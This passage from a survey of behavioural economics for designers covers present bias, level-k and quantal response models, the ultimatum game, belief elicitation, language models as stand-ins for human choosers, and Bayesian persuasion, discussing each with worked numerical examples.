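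Distrust is harder to rule out, because it can produce the same pair of answers. Suppose a perfectly patient person trusts cash in hand but thinks any promised payment has a one-in-five chance of never arriving. Tomorrow's $120 is worth 0.8 × 120 = $96 on average, so they take the $100 today. When both payments are at least a month away, both are promises, worth $80 and $96 on average, so they choose the $120. An economist who ignored the doubt would report a β of 0.8. The cause matters because a guarantee would change this person's choice, while a commitment device would not help them.

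Experimenters try to make the earlier and later payments equally credible and equally easy to collect. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive, and split the fee for taking part so that everyone received something on both dates. Many later studies copied them. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers 67 articles, of which 46 dealt with doubts about payment and 52 equalised the trouble of collecting it.

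Uncertainty can also hide present bias. Experimenters usually carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, so even an "immediate" consequence is only a possibility when the person chooses. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. If this result holds more widely, standard experiments understate how strongly people react to a task or treat that is both immediate and certain.

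Another precaution is to run a longitudinal experiment, in which researchers question participants again on day 30. Most experiments put both questions in one session and assume that a person's answer about today and tomorrow is the one they will give when day 30 arrives. Asking again tests for a reversal more directly, but it costs more and some participants drop out.

### How widespread the patterns are

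*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey, analysing answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Everyone first chose between receiving about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more if they waited a year, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. Later questions tested for five patterns.

| Pattern | Answers that show it |
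|---|---|
| Absolute magnitude | $500 now over $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year over $5,000 now |
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year |
| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Takes $500 now instead of waiting a year for $50 more, but waits for $550 instead of paying $50 to have the money now |
| Present bias | $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one |
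| Subadditivity | Discounts more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together |

All five anomalies appeared in every country, and 54% of people showed at least one. The most common was gain–loss asymmetry, at 40.1%. It is inconsistent because someone who gives up $50 to have money a year sooner should also be willing to pay $50 more to keep it a year longer. Delay–speedup asymmetry is a framing effect, since both versions offer the same two sums on the same two dates, and the wording only changes which sum the person treats as already theirs. Subadditivity is the hardest to reconcile with theory. If the value of a reward depends only on its date, the discount over two years must equal the discounts over each year combined, so no discount formula of that kind, hyperbolic or otherwise, can explain subadditivity.

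Differences between countries explained at most a fifth of the variation in how much people discounted, and between 2% and 8% of the variation in each pattern. Poorer people were not distinctly more inconsistent than others. People in countries with high inflation preferred immediate money much more strongly, which is sensible because at 50% inflation, $550 in a year buys only what $367 buys now. They also showed fewer of the patterns, apart from gain–loss asymmetry, probably because someone who always takes the money now never makes contradictory choices.

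The survey is good evidence that these inconsistencies are not limited to American students, but much weaker evidence about β. Its present-bias question compares the first year with the second, so a hyperbolic discounter, a beta-delta discounter and a person who distrusts promises would all give the same answers. The sums were hypothetical, but that is probably a minor flaw, because meta-analyses that Cheung cites found no difference between real and hypothetical rewards in estimates of impatience or present bias.

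### Money and effort

Most estimates of β come from choices about money, which are poorly suited to studying temptation. The formula concerns pleasure or discomfort at the moment a person feels it, and a payment causes neither until the person spends it. Someone with savings can buy the same dinner tonight whether the payment comes today or tomorrow. Someone with a credit card at 20% a year can borrow $100 for a day for about five cents, so they should choose $120 tomorrow over $100 today, however tempting the dinner is. A rational person with strong present bias would therefore show a β of 1 in a money experiment.

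However, Andreoni and colleagues found in 2018 that participants tended to judge such payments in isolation, without considering what they could borrow or lend. So some present bias may still show up in money choices, but how much depends on how each person thinks of the payment.

Unlike money, an hour of tedious transcription can't be saved or borrowed. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) reports a longitudinal experiment in which participants divided tasks between two dates, then divided them again when the first date arrived. Compared with a parallel experiment on money, which found very little inconsistency over time, choices about work were considerably more inconsistent, with participants shifting tasks away from the present. Those who postponed the most work were also more likely to want a binding commitment.

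Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the *convex time budget*, a method in which participants split a sum of money or an amount of work between two dates at a given rate of interest. The average β was about 0.95. It was 0.98 for money, too close to 1 to rule out chance, and 0.88 for effort. Researchers seem to have reported low values of β more readily than high ones, particularly for effort. Three methods of correcting for this raised the effort figure to 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99, the last of which leaves almost no present bias. The effort figures rest on 24 estimates from nine studies, so the gap between money and effort is likely but not certain.

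*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and was not limited to one method. After correction for selective reporting, its estimate of β for money was 0.938, with an interval from 0.905 to 0.972. For other rewards the estimate was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume, such as food. Leaving ordinary impatience aside, a person with a β of 0.938 wants about $106.60 later in place of $100 now, and a person with a β of 0.750 wants about $133.

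These figures for money are less settled than the narrow interval suggests. A 2021 version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, gave a corrected figure of 0.87 and found that estimates had been drifting towards 1 over the years. Cerrone and colleagues, who separated the two kinds of reward within one experiment, estimated β for money at between 0.95 and 1.09 and found roughly as many participants biased towards the future as towards the present.

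Present bias also depends on what counts as "now". Money experiments that paid the immediate reward before participants left the room found more present bias than those that paid it by the end of the day. In an effort experiment cited by Imai and colleagues, a delay of a few hours weakened the bias substantially. Designers who want to reduce temptation may therefore not need to ask people to choose weeks ahead.

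### Sums that look like impatience

Even the modest present bias that researchers find in money choices may not be a response to time. Oprea's mirrors removed the risk from lotteries but kept the arithmetic, and *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) removed the delay from delayed payments in the same way. In the study, 500 people valued delayed payments of $40 to $52, and also immediate payments that required the same calculation. In place of "$50 in 12 months", they saw "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4%. The computer paid the result immediately, so this payment was worth 50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64 to anyone, however patient.

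People undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. The yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell as the number of reductions rose, 86% as steeply as it did for real delays. When the researchers fitted the beta-delta formula to these immediate payments, they recovered the true monthly factor of 0.96 and a β of 0.85, which most economists would call strong present bias, even though the task involved no delays.

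Suppose a person's true discount rate is 4% a month, but they find the calculation hard, so their answer moves a fifth of the way towards $25, the middle of the scale.

| $50 after | True value | Answer | Implied discount per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48.00 | $43.40 | 13.2% |
| 12 months | $30.64 | $29.51 | 4.3% |
| 84 months | $1.62 | $6.30 | 2.4% |

A person with exponential preferences can look very impatient about the next month and patient about the next seven years if their answers respond too little to the length of the delay. The hyperbolic pattern then comes entirely from those answers.

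Other results make it likely that mistakes also produce the pattern when the delays are real. People who misvalued the immediate payments tended to give similar answers about the matching delays, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment on delays alone, 645 participants said how sure they were of each answer, and answered some questions twice. Where people were certain and consistent, the fall in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in the other answers. The same link with uncertainty appeared among 500 people choosing between real food-delivery vouchers. When the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebra and set a time limit, the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

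The objection to Oprea's lottery study, that participants confused the two tasks, is weaker here. The main comparison uses only the task each person saw first, so those valuing shrunken payments had not yet heard of any delays. Careless answers could still account for part of the pattern, as they could with lotteries. But whether people were careless or honestly found the task difficult, researchers measuring present bias cannot infer from the shape of the curve how people feel about waiting. A better objection is that valuing "$50 shrunk 12 times" is a compound percentage problem, while a person thinking about next year's money may not calculate anything.

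The direct test for reversals gave a different result. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future, the yearly discount rate for real delays fell by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts, and the drop was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers. In the immediate payments, adding the same number of steps to both options raised the rate. So some present bias over money remains after allowing for mistakes, but much less than the fitted β implies. *Quasi-exponential discounting* (Cheung, MacGibbon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap. Its fitted β was 0.833, yet moving both dates made no difference to participants' choices.

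This weakens the case for using a β from money experiments in a user model and suggests that even the corrected average of 0.938 may be too low. It provides little evidence about temptation, because none of these experiments offered people cake or cigarettes, or asked them to do an unpleasant hour of work. Enke and colleagues suspect that difficult comparisons also distort choices about consumption, but they did not test this. The work experiments compare the same amount of effort today and on another day, which leaves less room for errors about the length of a delay.

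### Which choice to serve

The distinction between mistakes and preferences is more complicated here than it was for gambles. Someone who misjudges a seven-year delay would correct the mistake if they saw the right figure. But someone who plans to wait for $120 and then takes $100 on day 30 may understand both options perfectly. Their earlier and later choices conflict, and more information won't settle which one an adviser should respect. Economists usually side with the plan, arguing that it reflects how the person ranks every pair of dates except those that include today. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which of the person's views should count, and someone who enjoys an unplanned evening out might not accept it.

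The right remedy for undersaving depends on its cause. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $4,322 in thirty years, but a saver who ignores compounding will expect only $2,500. Showing them the right number may be enough. A saver who knows the number and still spends the money every payday needs it moved to savings before it reaches their current account, with the option to cancel the transfer a few days in advance but not on the day.

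## Imperfect strategic reasoning and noisy choice

The departures described so far affect a person choosing alone. When results depend on what other people do, choosing well also requires forecasting their choices, and a wrong forecast leads to a poor choice even if the person reasons perfectly from it. Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone's forecast is correct. Experiments with two simple games give an idea of how often that assumption fails.

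### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can never be more than 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone realises this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44. Repeating the argument leads to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0.

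In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play the game in four groups for a prize of about $13. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody guessed 0. The best guess was about 25, so a guess of 0 would have lost. The equilibrium guess of 0 is a best response only if everyone else also guesses 0, so a rational player with accurate beliefs about this group would not have chosen it.

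Guesses moved closer to the equilibrium with experience. The same groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one, and their median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. In other sessions Nagel multiplied the average by 4/3, which makes 100 an equilibrium, and 68% of players chose 100 in the last round. An equilibrium forecast is therefore more plausible for people who repeat an interaction and see the results than for people who use a system once. Guesses also depend on who is playing. When Richard Thaler ran the two-thirds game for readers of the *Financial Times* in 1997, the winning number was 13.

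### Limited depth of reasoning

*Level-k* models explain the first-round guesses by assuming people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player does not think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and guesses 22. Almost half of the first guesses in Nagel's two-thirds sessions were close to 33 or 22, and no more than 10% came from deeper reasoning.

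In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The number of reasoning steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. That average makes 22% of people level 0 and 33% level 1. In Nagel's guessing game, a level-2 player believes everyone else is one of those two types, expects an average guess of 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 27. The whole population would average about 33.5, a little below what Nagel found.

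The two models make different predictions for very deep thinkers. A level-10 player in the level-k model guesses less than 1 and loses, while one in the cognitive hierarchy model guesses about 22 and has a good chance of winning. The cognitive hierarchy model better describes a skilled player who understands that others are less skilled.

Both models need an assumption about what a level-0 player does before they can make a prediction. Fifty is a natural starting point in the guessing game, but a negotiation or a web form has no obvious equivalent. The levels are also hard to carry over from one setting to another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found in 2015 that a person's estimated level in one family of games was unrelated to their level in another. The models also don't explain learning. In Nagel's later rounds, the most common guess was still about two steps below the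 previous average, so guesses fell because the starting point fell, not because people reasoned more deeply.

### The logit rule

A level-k player may hold the wrong beliefs but never makes a slip in acting on them. *Noisy response* models allow for slips. In the standard form, the *logit rule*, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(θ × U(a)) / Σ exp(θ × U(b)), summing over all options b

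where θ (theta) measures precision. At θ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as θ grows the choice approaches a best response. With two options, only the difference in utility matters. If θ is 2 per dollar, people choose an option that is better by $1 about 88% of the time, but one that is better by three cents only 51% of the time. Expensive mistakes are rare and cheap ones are common.

The rule changes the bus company's problem. Its computed best policy was to check just over 10% of passengers, which makes buying a $3 ticket three cents cheaper on average than risking the $30 fine. The table shows the company's earnings per passenger if everyone best-responds and if passengers instead follow the logit rule with θ at 2 per dollar.

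| Passengers checked | Advantage of buying | Share who buy (logit) | Earnings, best response | Earnings, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | $0.03 | 51% | $2.50 | $1.04 |
| 13% | $0.90 | 86% | $2.35 | $1.92 |
| 16% | $1.80 | 97% | $2.20 | $2.12 |
| 20% | $3.00 | 99.8% | $2.00 | $1.99 |

Going from 10.1% to 16% costs the company about 30 cents in extra checks and brings in $1.38 in extra fares.

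The same thing happens in any equilibrium design that leaves the user indifferent between two replies. Under the logit rule, half the users choose each reply, however precise they are. The designer loses half the difference between what the two replies are worth to it. The user loses nothing by giving the reply the designer doesn't want, and so has no reason to be more careful. A message that reveals just enough to tip a reader's decision has this weakness too.

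A designer who does not know θ should err towards a larger margin. Checking 20% of passengers instead of 16% costs the bus company 13 cents, while checking 10.1% costs it more than a dollar.

### When both sides are noisy

When people play a game against each other, each has to allow for the others' mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a *quantal response equilibrium* as a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. Players make errors in choosing but have correct beliefs about how the others will play. In the logit version, play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero.

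In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, one player chose Top or Bottom and the other chose Left or Right. The first player earned 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise. The second player earned 40 cents when the first earned 80, and 80 cents when the first earned 40. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each option half the time, and people came close to that. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's prize for Top-Left to $3.20. The first player still chooses Top half the time in the new equilibrium, since any other mix would give the second player a reason to favour one side, but 96% of first players chose Top.

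Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that a bigger prize leads more noisy choosers to pick Top, but it gets the size of the increase wrong. If utility equals money and both players have the same θ, the logit version never predicts that more than about 85% choose Top. Quantal response equilibrium also doesn't explain why guesses in the two-thirds game cluster at both 33 and 22.

How much the theory rules out depends on the assumptions about errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. Defenders answer that modest conditions, such as better options being chosen more often, are enough to restrict it, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* shows this for a game like Goeree and Holt's. Both points are right,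 so a good fit means little if the analyst chose the form of the errors after seeing the data. An estimate of θ from one set of users that correctly predicts the behaviour of another is much better evidence.

### The ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest possible positive amount.

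People rarely make such offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* reports an average offer of 42.3% in a later set of 97 observations. Fear of refusal explains part of this generosity. In the dictator game, where the other person cannot refuse, people typically give only 20% to 30%, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

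According to Camerer's 2003 textbook *Behavioral Game Theory*, responders seldom reject offers of 40% to 50% of the money, and they reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time. The table uses a smooth logit curve with 50% acceptance at an offer of 20 out of 100 and 95% acceptance at 45.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 24% | 21.2 |
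| 20 | 50% | 40.0 |
| 30 | 76% | 53.5 |
| 36 | 87% | 55.6 |
| 40 | 91% | 54.8 |
| 50 | 97% | 48.6 |

The best offer is about 36, and the equilibrium offer of 1 earns less than a fifth as much. The acceptance rate for an offer of 1 is an extrapolation, but even if half of responders accepted it, the proposer would average 49.5, less than from offering 36. Ordinary proposers, who offer 40% on average, do nearly as well as possible.

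Refusing money can be rational, because the rational benchmark doesn't specify what people want. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike getting less than others. A responder's utility is then their own share minus α (alpha) times the gap between the proposer's share and theirs. With α at one third, a responder offered 15 out of 100 would value acceptance at 15 − 70/3 = −8.3 and refuse, since refusal is worth 0. At an offer of 20, they would be indifferent. The equilibrium design fails here because the designer is wrong about the payoffs of a user who may be reasoning perfectly well.

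The distinction affects the remedy. A designer who assumes that responders want only money, and adds logit noise to explain refusals, can never predict that more than half will refuse a positive offer. If the designer fits the noise to the 95% acceptance at 45, the best offer appears to be 22, with predicted average earnings of 63. On the curve in the table, an offer of 22 would earn about 44. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, treats the taste for fairness as a product of limited computation, but the money-only calculation is wrong whether or not that is true.

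Raising the stakes in the ultimatum game affects proposers' offers less than responders' refusals. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) found almost no effect on offers (d = 0.02), while Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer refusals when more money was at stake. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported that refusals fell almost to zero when they ran the game in poor villages in northeast India with sums worth many months' wages. A forecast based on $10 experiments would overstate how often people reject a large settlement.

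### A payment rule for honest answers

Economists often pay people to report how likely they think an event is, using a payment rule that makes an honest answer the best response. In the *binarized scoring rule*, a person who reports a probability q wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. Given the person's beliefs, an honest report maximizes their chance of winning, so it is the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher chance to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk.

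Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule with students who already knew the right answer. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, the screen showed the chance that it was red, and the students first had to report that chance back. The prize was $8. When the chance was 80%, various reports had these consequences.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
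|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students heard that honest reports would maximise their chance of winning. Some also saw how the payment worked, with the two chances of winning updating on screen as they moved a slider. Those students gave false reports 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for students who did not see the numbers. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. A third group began without the numbers but learned after every round what each report had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

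Mistakes were easy to make because, as the table shows, a report ten points off lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by only one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. But the logit rule does not explain the direction of the errors. When the truth is 80%, reports of 70% and 90% lower the chance of winning equally, so noise alone should make them equally common. Students who saw the numbers leaned towards the middle, where the two chances of winning are closer together. Some of them explained afterwards that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whatever happened. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who did this. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean towards the middle, but students still gave false reports 32.5% of the time.

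In a separate test, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked people only to choose a pair of chances. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance, so the problem was the incentives, not confusion about what a belief is. The errors also changed a scientific conclusion. In a repeat of a well-known study of competitiveness, men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the payment details, as in the original, but the difference disappeared when participants saw them.

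Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review the wider evidence and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. This suggests that designers need to test a system on people who see what they will see in practice, even if they have a proof about how a best-responding user would behave. It doesn't justify hiding how the system pays people, because without the numbers participants have to take the designer's word that honesty is best, and those who distrust the designer may not believe it.

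### Learning the user model from data

Another approach is to estimate the user model from a large record of choices. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used *choices13k*, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Earlier studies had relied on a few dozen problems, often picked to expose a particular anomaly. Neural networks trained on the collection predicted choices better than the classic theories. The best interpretable model they extracted was a mixture in which people value money and weigh probabilities differently from one problem to another.

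Theory still helps when data are scarcer. Ido Erev and colleagues ran a competition in 2015 in which teams predicted people's choices in problems the teams had not seen. The winners were variants of the organisers' model, BEAST. In this model, people combine a rough sense of each option's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes. A hybrid that fed BEAST's predictions into a machine-learning program won the next competition, in 2018. Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that this hybrid also beat neural networks trained on large datasets.

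*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach beyond gambles by further training a large language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

Critics dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not establish that a system works as people do. These objections matter less to a designer who needs only a forecast, as long as the new situation resembles the training data, but a new policy often does not. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found a more worrying problem. When they replaced the instructions in some of the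 tasks with an order to pick a particular answer, Centaur kept producing the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests it will not forecast how users respond to a change of instructions.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

General-purpose language models need no special training data, so designers can ask them what users will do. But these models tend to overrate people's rationality, and Liu and colleagues found that more capable models did this more. In their 2024 tests, the correlation between a model's forecasts of people's choices and the gamble with the higher average payoff rose from 0.57 for a small model to 0.94 for GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

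Much of the later evidence comes from having language models play in people's place. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a comparison in which models guessed about 18 in the two-thirds game, against 37 for people. Teo's own experiments used a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot. People start by contributing about half their money and give less in later rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Adding randomness to the models' answers widened their spread but did not reproduce the different types of player found among people. These were open models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to newer ones.

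Two studies from 2026 that include newer models reach similar conclusions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models with people on risky choices and found that models trained to reason at length were close to rational, while conversational ones were slightly more human-like. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with human data from a spending survey, a set of economic games including the ultimatum game, and a field experiment on job offers. In the games, the language models were good at giving the most typical human answer, and several gave it more reliably than a randomly chosen person would, but they did not reproduce the variation in people's answers. In the field experiment, the share of applicants choosing a flexible job changed gradually with the difference in pay, whereas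 the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

A designer looking for the best offer loses money by ignoring how much people vary. If a language model correctly learns that the typical responder in the ultimatum game accepts offers of at least 20 out of 100, and applies that threshold to everyone, it will recommend an offer of 20, the least the typical responder would accept. Half of the responders refuse that offer, so the proposer earns 40 on average, when the best offer would earn 55.6.

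Saxena and colleagues had more success with *decision models*, a new kind of AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The four strongest matched the spread of human responses better than the language models did in all three settings, although they were worse at matching the typical answer in the games. About 25% to 30% of the real job applicants seem to have chosen at random, but the models that gave sensible answers did so less than 10% of the time. Inattentive users are a separate problem for a design because a safety margin doesn't change their behavior. If a quarter of the bus company's passengers paid no attention and bought a ticket half the time, one passenger in eight would ride free no matter how often the company checked tickets.

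## Messages designed for a receiver who reasons perfectly

A company can influence people by choosing what they learn, as well as by setting prices or fines. A shop decides which reviews to display, a school decides how finely to grade, and a manufacturer decides how strict a test to run before putting a quality mark on a product. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, published in 2011, describes how a *sender* can best choose what information to reveal to a *receiver*, who then acts on it. The sender's plan works only if the receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule and then chooses the best action given those beliefs.

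### A seller who chooses the inspection

*On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) illustrates the theory with an online retailer that inspects its products. Suppose 40% of the products are good. The buyer gets a payoff of 1 for buying a good product or turning down a bad one, and 0 otherwise, so buying is a best response when the chance of a good product is at least 50%. The seller only wants to sell. With no inspection, nobody buys, and with perfectly accurate inspection, 40% of the products sell.

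The seller can do better with a lax inspection, as long as it commits to the rule, which means announcing it in advance and following it whatever the inspector finds. If μ is the prior probability that a product is good, the best rule passes every good product and passes a bad one with probability

μ / (1 − μ) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

Out of 100 products, 40 good ones and 40 bad ones pass. A buyer who sees a pass thinks the product has a 50% chance of being good, and buys. The seller therefore sells 80% of its products. It can't sell more, because a rational buyer won't buy if bad products outnumber good ones among those that pass.

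The seller does not lie, since the buyer knows how lax the inspection is. But the buyer gains nothing from the inspection, because following its result leads to the right choice 60% of the time, the same as never buying.

Like the bus company's 10% rate of ticket checks, this rule leaves the user exactly indifferent, and the theory assumes that indifferent buyers buy. Suppose instead that buyers follow the logit rule with precision θ = 5. A buyer who thinks a product has probability b of being good then buys it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10b)), which is 50% at b = 0.5. The seller can aim for any belief b between 0.4 and 1 by passing bad products with probability μ(1 − b) / ((1 − μ)b).

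| Belief after a pass | Bad products that pass | Sales, perfect buyers | Sales, logit buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (everything passes) | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 44% | 67% | 49% |
| 0.68 | 31% | 59% | 51% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 50% | 48% |
| 1.00 (full disclosure) | 0% | 40% | 40% |

When buyers choose by a logit rule, the disclosure rule that is optimal for perfectly rational buyers sells no more than full disclosure, for any prior below 0.5 and any θ. It doubles the number of products that pass, but half of the buyers then turn them down. The seller does best with a stricter rule that aims for a belief of about 0.68.

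A seller who doesn't know θ loses few sales by guessing. The best target is about 0.73 if θ is 2 and about 0.62 if θ is 10, and a seller who aims for 0.68 comes within two percentage points of maximum sales in both cases. Aiming for 0.5 loses far more sales than misjudging θ.

### How people respond to the evidence

Tang and Ho tested the two models of the buyer on 400 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y, which held red and blue balls in known proportions. The computer picked an urn, drew a ball from it and showed the worker the colour. The worker then guessed the urn and earned three cents for a correct guess. The computer picked urn X with probability 0.4 for half of the workers and 0.2 for the rest. Urn X stands for a good product, a red ball for a pass, and a guess of X for a purchase.

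The proportions varied so that a red ball would lead a Bayesian to a belief in X of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. A perfect reasoner who reaches a belief of 0.6 makes the same choice whatever the starting probability. But workers given a starting probability of 0.2 chose X at different rates from those given 0.4, after evidence that should have left both groups with the same belief. The share choosing X also rose gradually with the strength of the evidence, whereas best responses would jump at a belief of 0.5.

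Tang and Ho fitted a model that combines the logit rule, a bias in updating and a fraction of workers who guess at random. Its prediction error on held-out data was 0.05 with a prior of 0.2 and 0.04 with a prior of 0.4. The standard model, with the same allowance for random guessers, had an error of 0.12 in both cases.

When the prior was 0.4, the workers' choices implied that the sender's best rule would lead to a belief between 0.6 and 0.7 after a red ball, close to the target for the logit buyers above. Tang and Ho calculated this from choices they had already collected and did not test the rule on new people. They also counted only the guesses of X that followed a red ball. This probably understates the benefit of stricter rules, which produce more blue balls, because careless workers sometimes guess X after those too.

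The experiment is a narrow test, since the payments were tiny and the workers saw explicit percentages, which real buyers rarely do. But the workers had all the information they needed to act as the theory predicts, and their behavior still undermined both of its assumptions about the receiver.

### Where the theory does well

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, test the theory under fairer conditions. In their experiment, 384 students at New York University played 25 rounds in fixed roles, with new partners each round, and the researchers analysed the last ten. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender announced a rule for how often to send each message for each colour of ball.

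The experiment varied how binding this announcement was. The message followed the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise the sender could privately depart from the rule after seeing the ball. In half of the conditions senders could lie about the colour, and in the other half they could withhold it but not lie.

The theory predicts that a stronger commitment makes messages more informative when senders can lie, but less informative when they can only withhold the colour. If senders can lie and the announcement is barely binding, every sender will say "red", so the message is uninformative. If senders can only withhold the colour, a receiver who hears nothing should suspect a blue ball, so the colour is revealed even without any commitment. A stronger commitment then lets senders hide more. In the table, informativeness is the correlation between the ball's colour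 and the guess that a perfect reasoner would make.

| | 20% binding | 80% binding | 100% binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Both trends ran in the predicted direction. Receivers also understood commitment, since they responded strongly to the announced rule when it was fully binding and largely ignored it when it was not. This is good evidence that the theory identifies the right influences on behavior, at least among students with practice.

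The sizes of the effects were further from the theory's predictions. Under full commitment, the ability to lie should make no difference, yet messages were more than twice as informative when senders could only withhold information as when they could also lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to senders. When the announcement was 80% binding, about three in ten of the senders' strategies were the same before and after the sender saw the ball, so they made no use of the power to commit. Software that computes its messages would use that power, so a designer has more to learn from how the receivers behaved.

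The best rule against these receivers still concealed something, as the theory predicts, but less than the equilibrium rule. The estimates imply that a sender who could lie should have aimed for a belief of about 0.57 after the persuasive message, and a sender who could only withhold information should have aimed for about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium for both. Two experiments with different people, payments and instructions therefore both suggest that a sender should reveal more than in equilibrium.

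Fréchette and colleagues explain gradual responses differently from the logit model. Most of their receivers had a personal threshold and guessed red whenever the evidence passed it. The thresholds differed, so the average response rose smoothly even though individuals behaved fairly consistently. Which explanation is right matters to a sender who can learn each person's threshold and tailor the message, but not to one who must use the same rule for everyone.

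### Choosing which facts to disclose

In a related problem, the sender can't design a test but can choose which true facts to mention. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes two such agents that Kraus built with Amos Azaria and colleagues. The first followed an equilibrium computed for a fully rational person. The second used a model learned from data, in which people weigh each option's features in their own way and respond with some randomness.

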